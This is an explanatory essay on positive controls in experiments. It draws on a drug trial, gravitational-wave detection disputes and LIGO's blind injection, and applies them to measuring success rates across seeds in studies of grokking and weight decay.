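# Positive controls in studies of training dynamics: checking a measured success rate against a known effect

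## What a positive control and a training success rate are

A positive control is a condition in which a known effect should appear. Researchers run it to check that their experiment can detect that effect. Laboratory biologists and drug testers use positive controls routinely, and some researchers who study how neural networks learn now use them too. These researchers have started to report a success rate, the share of training runs that reach a stated goal, instead of the result of a single run. Before they trust this new measurement, they want to check that it changes when a known effect is present.

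Suppose a technician tests a swab for a virus and finds no viral genetic material. The patient may not have the virus, or the test may have failed because the swab picked up too little tissue or a reagent had gone bad. To separate these cases, the US public health agency CDC (2023) instructs laboratories using its coronavirus test to look for a human gene in the same swab, which should appear whether or not the patient has the virus. If the two viral markers are negative and the human gene appears, the laboratory reports "not detected". If all three are negative, the result is invalid and the laboratory repeats the test. If the viral markers appear and the human gene does not, the result still counts as positive. So this control matters for a null result, meaning a comparison or test in which no difference was detected, and hardly at all for a detection.

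In other studies the separation is seldom so clean. Shephard, Lea and Hempel de Ibarra (2015), in *'The thieving magpie'?*, tested the folk belief that magpies steal shiny things. They set piles of screws, rings and foil 30 cm from piles of nuts, and in 64 tests wild magpies touched a shiny object twice, according to the University of Exeter's *New study takes the shine off magpie folklore*. Birds that never noticed the piles would have produced much the same count. Schweinfurth and Frommen (2024), in *Beyond the null*, treat the nuts as the positive control, because the magpies that took the food must have come, looked and been willing to pick things up. But the birds also fed less when objects, shiny or not, lay nearby. So although the control rules out inattention, the magpies may still have had a mild liking for shiny things that a fear of new objects outweighed. Shephard and colleagues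 accordingly report only that they found no evidence of an "unconditional" attraction.

### Controls, baselines and replications

A negative control is a condition in which no effect should appear. Researchers run it to check that the experiment does not show one anyway. The CDC requires every batch to include a negative control, a blank with no genetic material. If the blank tests positive, something has contaminated the batch.

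Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025), in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, put both ideas into symbols. Write $Y_i(w)$ for the outcome that unit $i$, say a person, would show under treatment $w$. A treatment is a negative control if prior knowledge implies $Y_i(w) = 0$, and a positive control if it implies $Y_i(w) \neq 0$. (Their own terms are "null" and "non-null" control, since a known fall in blood pressure serves as well as a known rise.)

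Their running example, the effect of caffeine on blood pressure, also shows that a control, unlike a baseline, needs a prediction that can fail. The experimenter compares coffee with decaf, which is the baseline needed to estimate the effect. Sitting quietly is a negative control, because blood pressure should not change, and a drug known to raise blood pressure is a positive control. Decaf drinkers' blood pressure may well change a little, since fluid alone has that effect on some people, but nobody would conclude from this that the experiment was broken.

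In studies of training, the positive control is usually what Hunter and colleagues call a contrast, in which prior knowledge implies that $Y_i(w_a) - Y_i(w_c) \neq 0$ for two treatments $w_a$ and $w_c$, such as two values of a training setting. Researchers can't observe this difference directly and have to estimate it from a limited number of runs, so the control can fail simply because there were too few runs.

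A positive control may consist of repeating an earlier finding, as Schweinfurth and Frommen note, but its purpose differs from that of a replication. Someone who replicates a finding for its own sake doubts it and counts a failure against it, while someone who uses it as a control takes it as given and counts a failure against the new experiment. The effect must therefore be well established, because otherwise either the earlier finding or the new experiment could be at fault. A successful control demonstrates what drug regulators call assay sensitivity, the ability of a particular experiment to tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one. A failed control reveals a flaw, Hunter and colleagues write, but it cannot fix a badly designed experiment after the fact.

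### Runs, seeds and success

A neural network computes its answers using a large set of numbers called weights. A training run starts from initial weights, shows the network examples, and adjusts the weights step by step so that the answers improve. The initial weights, the order of the examples, and sometimes the examples withheld for testing are chosen at random. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so runs with different seeds are separate trials.

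The seed controls different things in different studies. In *Gradient-Descent Steps to Success over Mean Accuracy* (Poli and Yilmaz, 2026), it sets the initial weights. In *MLToolBench* (2026), which trains language-model agents to do machine-learning work, every run starts from the same partly trained model, and the seed changes the order of the tasks and the sampling of the agent's attempts. A success rate measured across seeds therefore accounts only for the randomness that the seed controls in that study.

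The success criterion is the rule that decides whether a run counts as a success. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) studies grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data. The paper counts a run as a success if its best held-out accuracy reaches 0.70. Held-out accuracy is the share of correct answers on examples the network did not train on. The success rate is the share of seeds whose run meets the criterion.

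Average accuracy can hide how often training succeeds. Poli and Yilmaz illustrate this with two imaginary learners, one that reaches an acceptable accuracy in half its runs and a terrible one in the rest, and another that always gives the same mediocre accuracy and never solves the problem. Suppose the target is 90%, the first learner scores 95% in half its runs and 45% in the rest, and the second always scores 70%. Both average 70%, but anyone who can make a few attempts will want the first.

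How many attempts? If a single run succeeds with probability $P$, then $R$ independent runs all fail with probability $(1-P)^R$. Setting the chance of at least one success, $1-(1-P)^R$, equal to a desired confidence $z$ and solving for $R$ gives the restart formula, which Poli and Yilmaz take from John Koza's work on evolving computer programs:

$$R = \frac{\log(1-z)}{\log(1-P)}$$

They round the result up to a whole run. For 99% confidence, $z = 0.99$. At $P = 0.2$ the formula gives $\log 0.01 / \log 0.8 \approx 20.6$, so 21 runs. At $P = 0.9$ it gives $\log 0.01 / \log 0.1 = 2$ runs. The learner that succeeds half the time needs 7 runs, and no number is enough for the one that never succeeds. The argument assumes that the user can recognize a good run and can afford to repeat runs. A company that can afford to train a model only once can't use restarts, so its chance of a good run remains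 $P$.

Real networks do split into successes and failures. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add numbers, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than any in training. At many model sizes, the accuracies formed a high cluster and a low one. They also took a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, randomly reset its last layers 80 times, and retrained each copy on a mixture of news text and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group of copies scored near 0% because they never learned the multiple-choice format, and the rest scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. A mean over runs like these describes very few of them and can mislead about the cause of a change. On a counting task, mean accuracy fell over some ranges of model size because the chance of success fell,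 while the mean among successful runs did not dip.

A success rate is a worse summary when the runs' scores form a single cluster around the threshold. Runs that score 0.69 and 0.71 then get opposite labels despite performing almost the same. Zhao and colleagues checked for this by replacing accuracy with a continuous measure of error, and still found two clusters.

### How uncertain a rate is

Nine successes in ten runs do not establish a success rate of 90%. The Wilson interval gives a range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. For $k$ successes in $n$ runs, with $\hat p = k/n$ and $c = 1.96$ for a 95% interval, its two ends are

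$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{c^2}{2n} \pm c\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{c^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{c^2}{n}}$$

For nine out of ten the numerator is $1.092 \pm 0.267$ and the denominator 1.384, so the interval runs from 0.60 to 0.98. It is lopsided around 0.9, as it should be, since a rate cannot exceed 1. The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm c\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, has zero width when every run succeeds, which would amount to certainty after ten tries. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a study in which language models generate training set-ups for robots, prints the Wilson intervals for every possible result of ten runs. Some of them are:

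| Successes in ten runs | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 to 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.06 to 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| 7 | 0.40 to 0.89 |
| 9 | 0.60 to 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.72 to 1.00 |

Confidence intervals for success rates from ten seeds are wide. Ootani treats differences of less than about 30 percentage points between two such rates as noise. Restart estimates are also imprecise. With two successes in ten runs, the restart formula gives 21 restarts, but the ends of the interval give 7 and about 80. More seeds narrow the interval. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports that when all of 50 seeds succeed, the interval for the chance that a new one will is 92.9% to 100%.

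The same formula can be used for a second common meaning of "success rate", the share of attempted tasks that one trained system completes. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) distinguishes the two meanings. It trains a controller for a robot arm from three seeds and gives each resulting controller 40 trials. At picking up and placing a cylinder, their success rates are 85%, 82.5% and 92.5%. A Wilson interval around the first figure, 34 successes in 40 trials, runs from about 71% to 93%. This interval indicates how the first controller might do on further trials, but not how a controller trained from a fourth seed would perform.

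### Comparing two conditions on the same seeds

Suppose researchers train under two conditions, A and B, using the same seeds for both. In this paired comparison, training with a given seed can succeed under both conditions, fail under both, succeed only under A, or succeed only under B. The exact McNemar test uses only the seeds whose outcomes differ between conditions. If the conditions have the same success rate, each of these seeds is equally likely to have succeeded under A or under B. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

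Suppose that, of 20 seeds, 12 have the same outcome under both conditions, 7 succeed only under B and 1 succeeds only under A. If the conditions did not differ in effect, each of the eight changed pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Eight tosses have $2^8 = 256$ possible outcomes, of which nine have at most one head and nine have at most one tail, so $p = 18/256 \approx 0.07$. The p-value would be the same with 2,000 seeds and the same eight changes. Five changed pairs that all go the same way give $p = 2/32 \approx 0.06$, so with fewer than six changed pairs the test cannot reach the usual 0.05 threshold, even if the effect is real.

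Ootani applies the test to 300 seeds, each used for two training runs that differ slightly in how the computer rounds its sums. The outcome changed for 49 seeds, 21 in one direction and 28 in the other, which gives $p = 0.39$. A split at least this uneven would often occur if both directions were equally likely. A large p-value doesn't prove that two rates are equal, so readers need other evidence that the experiment could have detected a difference. A positive control may provide it.

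### From a run to a reported rate

Several links connect a training run with a published success rate, and an error in any of them can hide a real effect or create a false one. A control need not test them all. In the CDC test, the human gene checks the swab and the extraction, and a separate positive control checks the reagents. For a success rate the links are these:

1. The training code, with its settings. A programmer may add an option and forget to connect it, in which case the two "conditions" are the same. A setting that nobody meant to study can also decide the result. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) under safety limits, lowering one cap on the size of each update raised the reward of three methods on one task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of a rival.

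2. The success criterion. Both the threshold and the treatment of failures matter. *SafeExplorer* (2026), which trains simulated walking robots, keeps seeds that never reach the threshold in the count as unsolved, and reports results at seven thresholds for each robot.

3. The choice of checkpoint, a saved state of the network at some moment in the run. *MLToolBench* evaluates the final checkpoint of every run and selects nothing on test performance. Ootani and Poli and Yilmaz count a run as a success if it reached the threshold at any evaluated moment. That rule can only raise the rate, and it includes runs that later lost what they had learned.

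4. The number of seeds. In *CRAX*, the 95% interval for the final score extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first few runs happened to agree.

5. The comparison. Pairing by seed helps only if the seed fixes the same things in both conditions. Ootani's pairs share the data split, the order of the examples and the initial weights. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, all five learning methods share one bank of 50 seeds, but the two that use neural networks first draw a separate stream of random numbers to set up their networks, so an equal seed number does not guarantee equal luck.

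## Two earlier cases: a drug trial and a gravitational-wave detector

Researchers in medicine and physics had trouble with positive controls long before anyone measured the success rate of training runs. In a 2002 trial of a herbal antidepressant, the positive control failed. In the dispute over the first claimed detections of gravitational waves, one side's detectors passed the control, but the other side objected that it used the wrong kind of signal.

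### A trial in which the known drug failed

Many people take extracts of St John's wort for depression, but earlier trials had produced conflicting results on whether it helps. *Effect of Hypericum perforatum (St John's Wort) in Major Depressive Disorder* (Hypericum Depression Trial Study Group, 2002) reports a trial in 340 outpatients with major depression at 12 American clinics. Eligible patients scored at least 20 on the Hamilton scale, a clinician's rating of symptoms on which a higher score means worse depression. The investigators randomly assigned 113 patients to St John's wort, 116 to a placebo and 111 to sertraline, a standard antidepressant that served as the positive control. For eight weeks, neither the patients nor the clinicians knew which treatment each patient was taking.

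The investigators chose two main outcomes in advance, the average fall in the Hamilton score and the share of patients with a full response. A patient had a full response if they finished with a Hamilton score of 8 or less and a clinician rated them "much improved" or "very much improved". This is a success criterion, much like a threshold on held-out accuracy.

| | St John's wort | Placebo | Sertraline |
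|---|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 113 | 116 | 109 |
| Average fall in Hamilton score | 8.68 | 9.20 | 10.53 |
| Full response | 27 (23.9%) | 37 (31.9%) | 27 (24.8%) |
| Partial response | 16 (14.2%) | 13 (11.2%) | 26 (23.9%) |
| No response | 70 (61.9%) | 66 (56.9%) | 56 (51.4%) |

(The sertraline column leaves out two patients whose entry scores turned out to be too low.)

Neither treatment beat the placebo on either main outcome. For the fall in Hamilton score, the p-value against placebo was 0.59 for St John's wort and 0.18 for sertraline. For full response, the p-values were 0.21 and 0.26, and both treatments had lower full-response rates than the placebo.

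### What a third arm tests

ICH's *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (E10, 2000), a guideline for drug regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States, treats assay sensitivity as a property of the individual trial. Assay sensitivity is the ability to tell effective treatments from less effective or ineffective ones, and neither the drug nor the rating scale guarantees it. The same drug can beat a placebo in one trial and fail in the next because patients skip their pills, take other medicines, or recover so well without treatment that the drug adds nothing.

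When a new drug fails to beat a placebo, either the drug does not work or the trial could not have shown that it does. Adding a third group, who take a drug already known to work, helps to distinguish these explanations. These patients attend the same clinics in the same weeks as the others, and the same clinicians rate them. If the known drug beats the placebo, the trial could detect an effect of that size, and a null result for the new drug is evidence against it. If the known drug also fails, the trial may have been unable to detect an effective drug.

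Without a third arm, investigators have to argue that similar trials in the past have regularly distinguished effective drugs from placebos. ICH lists depression among the conditions for which this argument is weak, because antidepressants known to work often fail to beat a placebo. The Study Group puts the failure rate at up to 35% of trials.

Why did sertraline fail here? One likely reason is that the trial was too small. The investigators had planned for a large effect, a full-response rate of 55% on St John's wort against 35% on placebo, and 112 patients per group gave them an 85% chance of detecting it. Sertraline's estimated effect on the Hamilton score was 0.24 standard deviations, which is about usual for an antidepressant. With $n$ patients per group and a true effect of $d$ standard deviations, the test statistic comes out on average at about

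$$d\sqrt{n/2} = 0.24 \times \sqrt{110/2} \approx 1.78$$

and it has to exceed 1.96 to reach the 0.05 threshold. A trial of this size would detect such an effect only about 43% of the time. Three other sertraline trials had found effects between 0.31 and 0.45, which would raise the chance to between 63% and 92%.

The dose and the success criterion may have contributed. The protocol capped sertraline at 100 mg a day, half the highest recommended dose, and only 36% of the sertraline patients reached the cap, against 54% of patients in each of the other groups. Clinicians apparently preferred to wait before raising the dose when a patient had partly improved. Sertraline produced twice the placebo's rate of partial responses, but the trial counted only full responses as successes. Counting partial responses too would have put sertraline ahead of the placebo, by 49% to 43%.

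### What the null on St John's wort can mean

The Study Group concluded that the trial did not support the use of St John's wort in moderately severe depression. They conceded that low assay sensitivity might explain the result, but pointed out that the herb showed no trend towards a benefit on any measure.

The lack of a trend in full response is weak evidence, because sertraline came out seven percentage points below placebo on that measure and this isn't taken to mean that sertraline prevents recovery. The Hamilton scores are more informative. If the group estimates are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference from placebo runs from 2.4 points worse to 1.4 points better for St John's wort, and from 0.6 points worse to 3.3 points better for sertraline. So a large benefit from St John's wort looks unlikely in these patients, but a benefit of 1.3 points, the estimate for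 sertraline, lies just inside the St John's wort interval.

Intervals like these account for the small number of patients, but not for anything that weakened the effect of every drug in the trial, such as skipped pills. Detecting that requires a positive control. In this trial, sertraline's estimated effect was close to its usual size, which suggests that the problem was too few patients rather than something that weakened the drugs' effects.

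The control did pass on one measure. Clinicians rated each patient's overall improvement on a seven-point scale, and sertraline beat the placebo ($p = 0.02$) while St John's wort did not. If this scale had been the main outcome, the null result for St John's wort would be fairly convincing. But the investigators compared sertraline with placebo on seven measures, and one success in seven is easier to get by luck than success on a measure named beforehand. The clinicians had also correctly guessed the treatment of 66% of the sertraline patients, which could have influenced their ratings, although a patient's visible recovery may have prompted the guess. Investigators who use a positive control need to decide in advance which measure it has to pass on.

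Leaving out either comparison group would have made the result look clearer than it was. Without the placebo, full-response rates of 24% and 25% would have suggested that St John's wort works as well as sertraline. ICH warns about this problem in trials that aim to show two treatments are equally good, since a trial that can't detect differences between treatments will tend to find them equal. Without sertraline, the trial would have looked like clear evidence that the herb has no effect. *Effectiveness of St John's wort in major depression*, which reports an earlier trial with only a placebo group for comparison, concluded that St John's wort "was not effective", even though 14 of 98 patients on the herb reached remission, against 5 of 102 on placebo.

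### Weber's detectors and the artificial pulses

Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, built the first working gravitational-wave detectors from large aluminium bars. General relativity predicts that a gravitational wave stretches and squeezes whatever it passes through, so a strong enough wave should set a bar ringing. Heat and local vibrations also make a bar ring, so Weber ran two bars far apart and counted coincidences, the moments when both signals crossed a threshold together. He estimated how many coincidences happened by chance by shifting one record in time against the other and counting again. A higher count with the records unshifted suggests that something disturbed both bars at once.

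From 1969 Weber reported such an excess. Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, recounts what followed. The rate was about a thousand times what physicists expected from calculations in general relativity, and six other experiments found nothing. As with the null result on St John's wort, there might have been no effect to find, or the experiments might have been unable to detect it, in this case because the detectors were badly built. So the critics ran a positive control by putting pulses of known energy into their bars and checking that the pulses appeared in the output.

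The signal processing determined whether a pulse appeared. The critics used a linear algorithm, which registers changes in both the size and the timing (the phase) of the bar's vibration. Weber preferred a nonlinear one, which registers only changes in the vibration's energy. A short push on a bar that is already ringing may raise its energy, lower it or leave it almost unchanged, depending on where the bar is in its swing, so the nonlinear algorithm can miss the push. The critics recovered their artificial pulses with the linear algorithm, but neither they nor Weber could do so with the nonlinear one.

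Weber conceded that the linear algorithm was better at finding short pulses. But for long stretches of his data, the nonlinear algorithm gave an excess of more than four standard deviations where the linear one gave almost nothing, and he concluded that real gravitational waves must come in longer pulses. He explained the difference by "proliferation": after one strong disturbance the bar rings for a long time, so its signal may cross the threshold repeatedly, and the nonlinear algorithm counts several coincidences where the linear one counts one. James Levine, one of the critics, answered that noise proliferates in the same way, so the effect doesn't make the signal easier to distinguish from noise. Weber's inference also assumed that his excess was real. If it came from a processing error, the difference between the algorithms was not evidence about the shape of gravitational waves.

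The critics tested the objection anyway. They ran the nonlinear algorithm on their own data and found no excess, and Ronald Drever searched for longer pulses and found none.

Weber had also suggested that a bar might hold stored energy that a weak wave could release, which would make the detectors more sensitive than anyone assumed. Drever and colleagues had already tested this. For two months they injected pulses too weak to see unless they released stored energy, and saw none. They also injected trains of five equal pulses. If the first pulse had used up stored energy, the later ones should have looked smaller, but all five were about the same height.

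Failing the positive control did not by itself invalidate Weber's detection, just as a failed positive control does not invalidate a detection in the CDC's coronavirus test. A method that misses short pulses might still have detected something else. A claimed detection depends more on negative controls, and Weber did poorly on those. He once reported coincidences between two detectors whose recordings turned out to have been made four hours apart. A gravitational wave crosses the Earth in less than a tenth of a second, so no wave could have caused them. He also admitted to a programming error that had produced false coincidences. By 1975 nearly all physicists had rejected his claim.

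### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins followed the dispute as it happened and drew from it an argument that he named the experimenters' regress. It runs as follows:

1. To find out whether waves as strong as Weber's reach the Earth, physicists need a good detector.
2. A good detector is one that gives the correct result.
3. The correct result is a detection if such waves exist, and no detection if they do not.
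4. Nobody knows whether such waves exist until a good detector has settled it, which leads back to the first step.

The circle often causes no trouble because everyone agrees on what a working instrument does. Collins had also studied physicists building a kind of laser that is hard to get right. They could test whether a laser worked by checking whether its beam vaporized concrete, but nobody had such a test for gravitational-wave detectors.

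Collins argues that calibration can show whether a detector works only if both sides accept that the artificial pulse acts on the bar as a gravitational wave would. The critics' pulses were electrostatic, and Collins thinks Weber could have held out longer by refusing to accept them as a stand-in. He could even have refused calibrations that used gravity itself, such as a pair of weights spinning next to the bar, because the pull of a nearby mass is not a travelling wave. In *Son of Seven Sexes* (1981), Collins argues that the dispute ended because critics began to publish unambiguous rejections. Most of the negative results were ambiguous, since each could mean either that there were no waves or that the experimenter lacked skill. The physicist Richard Garwin was the first to publish an unambiguous rejection, and others then did the same.

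Allan Franklin, a physicist turned historian and philosopher of science, replied in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994). He and Slobodan Perovic restate the reply in *Experiment in Physics* (1998), an article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They argue that physicists relied on more than calibration. The critics exchanged data and programs and confirmed one another's results. They also tried Weber's algorithm, searched for his longer pulses, and found mistakes in his analysis. There is no formal rule for how many such points are enough, but rejecting Weber's claim because of them was a reasoned judgment. In a note to the encyclopedia article, Franklin adds that the case is unusual, because in most physics experiments nobody doubts that the calibration signal is suitable.

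Collins published a reply, *A Strong Test of the Experimenters' Regress*, in the same year. In his summary of the exchange, he complains that Franklin seems to attribute to him the views that the critics behaved irrationally and that replication is impossible. He says he argues neither. He argues that the calibration "need not have resolved" the regress.

Much of this disagreement is about how much a control should be expected to prove. Collins is right that the pulses did not compel Weber to give up, and Franklin's own case rests on many other findings. But people can reject even strong evidence, so Weber's refusal doesn't show that the evidence was weak. When Weber named a specific way real waves might differ from the pulses, the critics could look for that difference, and they did. The tests favor Franklin's side of the argument about Weber, but Collins's question about stand-ins still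 applies to any positive control whose known effect differs from the effect under study.

### How close a stand-in has to be

A calibration signal always differs from the signal the experimenter is looking for, because otherwise the experimenter would already have the answer. The philosopher Nora Mills Boyd, in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* (2021), argues that this difference keeps calibration from being circular. Calibration relies on earlier procedures, which rely on others before them, until physicists reach assumptions that they adopt provisionally and revise if results go against them.

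A stand-in only has to resemble the unknown signal in the properties that affect the parts of the experiment under test. For example, a physicist may check a new spectrometer by looking for the known lines of hydrogen. This is a good check even if the real sample contains no hydrogen, because the instrument separates light by wavelength whatever substance emitted it.

Weber's bars are harder to judge, because his two possible objections concern different parts of the experiment. The length of a pulse affects the algorithm, so a test with short artificial pulses does not show how well the algorithm would find a long one, and the critics had to study that separately. The electrostatic origin of the pulse matters only for the first step, in which the wave sets the bar ringing. The sensor, amplifier and algorithm receive the same ringing whatever caused it. The artificial pulses therefore showed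 how much energy in the bar the critics could detect, but the critics needed theory to convert that energy into the strength of a wave.

An error in the theory would not explain why only Weber's bars responded to the waves. If waves deposit far more energy in a bar than physicists thought, everyone's estimate of the waves' strength would change, but the critics' bars should also have rung more strongly. Some of those bars closely resembled Weber's, and one group had made its experiment as similar to his as possible.

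A control can also be too close to the question in dispute. Boyd retells a quarrel from the 1660s between Robert Boyle and Christiaan Huygens, who had each built an air pump. Huygens removed the dissolved air from a column of water and found that the water stayed up in its tube when he pumped out the chamber around it, whereas ordinary water fell. Nobody yet understood this result, but Huygens came to use it as his known effect, the mark of a good pump. Boyle suspected that Huygens's pump left too much air behind. Michael Nauenberg repeated the experiments for a 2015 article and concluded that the water had stayed up because seventeenth-century pumps could not remove enough air, so a pump passed Huygens's test partly because it was weak.

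### LIGO's blind injection

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) uses lasers to compare the lengths of two long arms set at right angles. Its staff test it by hardware injection, in which they add an artificial signal to the digital control system so that the instrument responds as if a gravitational wave had passed. According to LIGO, in the run that it and its European partner Virgo ended in October 2010, a few members had permission to inject signals secretly. The analysts agreed not to learn how many signals had been injected, if any, until they had finished, and the answer was kept in a sealed envelope.

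On 16 September 2010 a strong signal appeared. The analysts nicknamed it the Big Dog because they placed its source in the constellation Canis Major. Nautilus' *The Cosmologists Who Faked It* says that location was wrong. The analysts alerted partners, who turned four robotic telescopes and an X-ray satellite towards it, and they wrote a paper announcing a discovery. On 14 March 2011 LIGO's management revealed that the signal was an injection, according to Laser Focus World's *False alarm raises integrity of LIGO report*.

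The injection tested almost every step from the detector to the announcement. The instruments responded and recorded the signal. A search that compared the data with predicted waveforms of merging stars and black holes found it easily, with an estimate that noise would produce such an event less than once in 7,000 years. A second search, for bursts of any shape, missed it because the estimate there was about once in 3.3 years, and the threshold for a detection was once in eight years (Hayama 2011). As with Weber's pulses, the same artificial signal passed one method of analysis and failed another. This time the comparison favoured the first search, because the signal and the predicted waveforms were based on the same theory.

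The next step was estimating the properties of the source, such as its masses. O'Shaughnessy, who helped lead the review of that step, writes in *Big Dig* that the collaborations had never before tested the estimation programs under realistic conditions. Keeping the injection secret also tested the analysts' judgement. A LIGO talk (2017) points out that scientists inclined to believe in the signal had reason to suspect a fake, while those inclined to dismiss it had reason to fear missing a real one. An announced injection could not have tested their judgement in this way, because everyone would have known the signal was fake.

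The control itself had faults. According to Hayama, whoever generated the signal used a less exact approximation to the waveform than the analysts did, and old code that reversed the sign of one detector's data. The injection, rather than the analysis, could therefore have caused a failure to recover the signal properly.

The artificial signal entered through the control system, so it could not test whether a passing wave changes the length of the arms as general relativity predicts. Collins had pointed to the same untested link in Weber's case. When a real signal arrived in September 2015, many of the scientists who first heard of it assumed it was another test, according to a technical note from LIGO.

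## How well known is the effect of weight decay on grokking?

Sertraline could serve as the positive control in the St John's wort trial because earlier trials had measured its advantage over a placebo. Ootani needed an equally well-known effect to check the grok-rate, the share of seeds whose run counts as having grokked. Ootani uses the effect of weight decay, a training setting that continually shrinks a network's weights towards zero. Based on *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022), Ootani expects the grok-rate to rise and then fall as weight decay increases. But *Omnigrok* measured how long networks take to grok and did not count how many succeed.

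### Grokking and the shrinking of weights

Addition modulo 10 keeps only the last digit of the sum, so 7 + 5 = 2. A researcher can train a network on some of the 100 ordered pairs of digits and test it on the rest. The network can get every training pair right by memorizing the answers, which doesn't help with the other pairs, or by learning a procedure that works for all of them. A network that groks memorizes first and generalizes much later.

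Power, Burda and colleagues (*Grokking*, 2022) first reported grokking in small transformers, the type of network behind language models. In their best-known example, a network learned division modulo 97 from half of all possible pairs of numbers. It fitted those pairs almost perfectly within 1,000 training steps, but took close to a million steps to do as well on the rest.

With weight decay, a training step changes each weight $w$ to

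$$w_{\text{new}} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w - \eta u$$

Here $u$ is the correction that the optimizer (the rule for updating weights) computes from the network's errors on the training examples, $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. With $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 1$, decay removes 0.1% of every weight at each step, so a weight that receives no correction halves in about 700 steps. With $\lambda = 0.01$, halving takes about 70,000 steps.

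*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) offers an intuitive account of why weight decay would help a network generalize. Memorizing more answers makes the network more complex, until the pull towards smaller weights balances the gain from memorizing further. A general procedure can produce the same answers with smaller weights, so weight decay favors it. Once the procedure works, weight decay removes the weights that stored the memorized answers.

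### What the papers of 2022 measured

Power and colleagues trained networks to combine rearrangements of five objects, and compared weight decay with other changes to training, such as added noise and different learning rates. For each training setup, they varied the coverage, the share of all possible inputs used for training, and recorded the best held-out accuracy within 100,000 steps, with three seeds per setting. Setting weight decay to 1 cut the number of examples needed by more than half compared with most of the other setups. Pulling the weights towards their initial values instead of zero worked almost as well, so a preference for small weights can explain only part of the benefit. They compared decay only with no decay, so their results don't show whether too much decay does harm.

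Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, varied weight decay together with the learning rate and sorted the outcomes into four phases. In "comprehension" the network generalizes without a long delay, and in "grokking" it does so after one. In "memorization" it fits only the training data, and in "confusion" it fails to do even that. Networks generalized only in a "Goldilocks zone" between memorization and confusion, so training could fail in two different ways. But a phase diagram gives each combination of settings a single label, and a combination at which half the seeds succeed can look the same as one at which all of them do. (Ootani's threshold of 0.70 counts comprehension and grokking alike as successes.)

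*Omnigrok* then proposed a mechanism based on the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark trained networks with the norm fixed at various values and plotted the loss, a measure of error, against the norm. As the norm increases, the training loss drops to near zero at some value $w_c$ and stays there, forming an L shape. The test loss is lowest near $w_c$ and rises on both sides, forming a U shape.

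A network whose norm $w_0$ is well above $w_c$ soon fits its training data, but at a norm where the test loss is high. From then on the training errors are tiny, so $u$ is close to zero and little except decay moves the weights. After $s$ steps the norm is about $w_0 e^{-\eta\lambda s}$, which reaches $w_c$ when

$$s \approx \frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\eta\lambda}$$

Doubling the weight decay should therefore halve the delay. In a toy experiment in which one small network learned to imitate another, the time to generalize was inversely proportional to weight decay, while the time to fit the training data did not depend on it. The same relation held for transformers trained to add modulo 113, over about two orders of magnitude. Some seeds were consistently slower than others, but each seed followed the relation.

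*Omnigrok* shows changes in delay and the accuracy curves of individual runs, but not a rise and fall in the share of successful seeds. Its U-shaped curve plots test loss against weight norm. It mentions too much decay only in a footnote warning that this drives the weights to zero, and in a remark that very high values disrupted training on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Ootani writes that weight decay "reproduces the Omnigrok inverted-U", but that inverted U is a prediction from the mechanism, which Liu, Michaud and Tegmark had not plotted.

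If every run stops after $S$ steps, a run groks in time only if the weight decay $\lambda$ is at least $\ln(w_0/w_c)/(\eta S)$. Seeds differ in how many steps they need, so the grok-rate rises as $\lambda$ increases. At a much higher $\lambda$, decay holds the weight norm below $w_c$, where the network cannot fit even its training data, and the grok-rate falls to zero.

### The sweeps of 2026

Several studies from 2026 trained networks at many values of weight decay and counted how many runs grokked. Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained each transformer on both addition and multiplication modulo 97. Every run with weight decay grokked, taking about 98,000 steps on average at a decay of 0.1 and about 13,000 at 1.0, the highest value tried. No run without weight decay grokked within the 50,000 to 250,000 steps allowed.

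These results also show how much a grok-rate depends on the length of training. If Xu had stopped every run at 30,000 steps, the grok-rate at decays of 0.1 and 0.2 would each have been zero out of three instead of three out of three. Even the runs that failed at zero decay may only have needed more training, since the best-known run of Power and colleagues used no weight decay and grokked after nearly a million steps.

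*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) provides the firmest evidence that the grok-rate rises with weight decay. Verma pooled four arithmetic operations, two transformer sizes and five seeds, giving 40 runs at each of seven decays. The grok-rate climbed steadily from 7 in 40 (95% Wilson interval 9% to 32%) at a decay of 0.003 to 40 in 40 (91% to 100%) at 0.07. In a separate sweep on addition, with 10 to 30 seeds per setting, nearly all runs grokked at decays between 0.1 and 2.0, but training collapsed at 10.

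Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, found that the grok-rate of a multilayer perceptron, a plain stack of layers, rose and then fell as weight decay increased. It went from zero in three runs to three in three, then back to zero when the decay doubled from 0.001 to 0.002. Three seeds are too few to establish any one of these rates, since the Wilson interval for three successes in three runs starts at 44%. But neighboring settings gave similar results, with nine successes in nine runs across the three decays from 0.0001 to 0.001 and none in six across the two highest.

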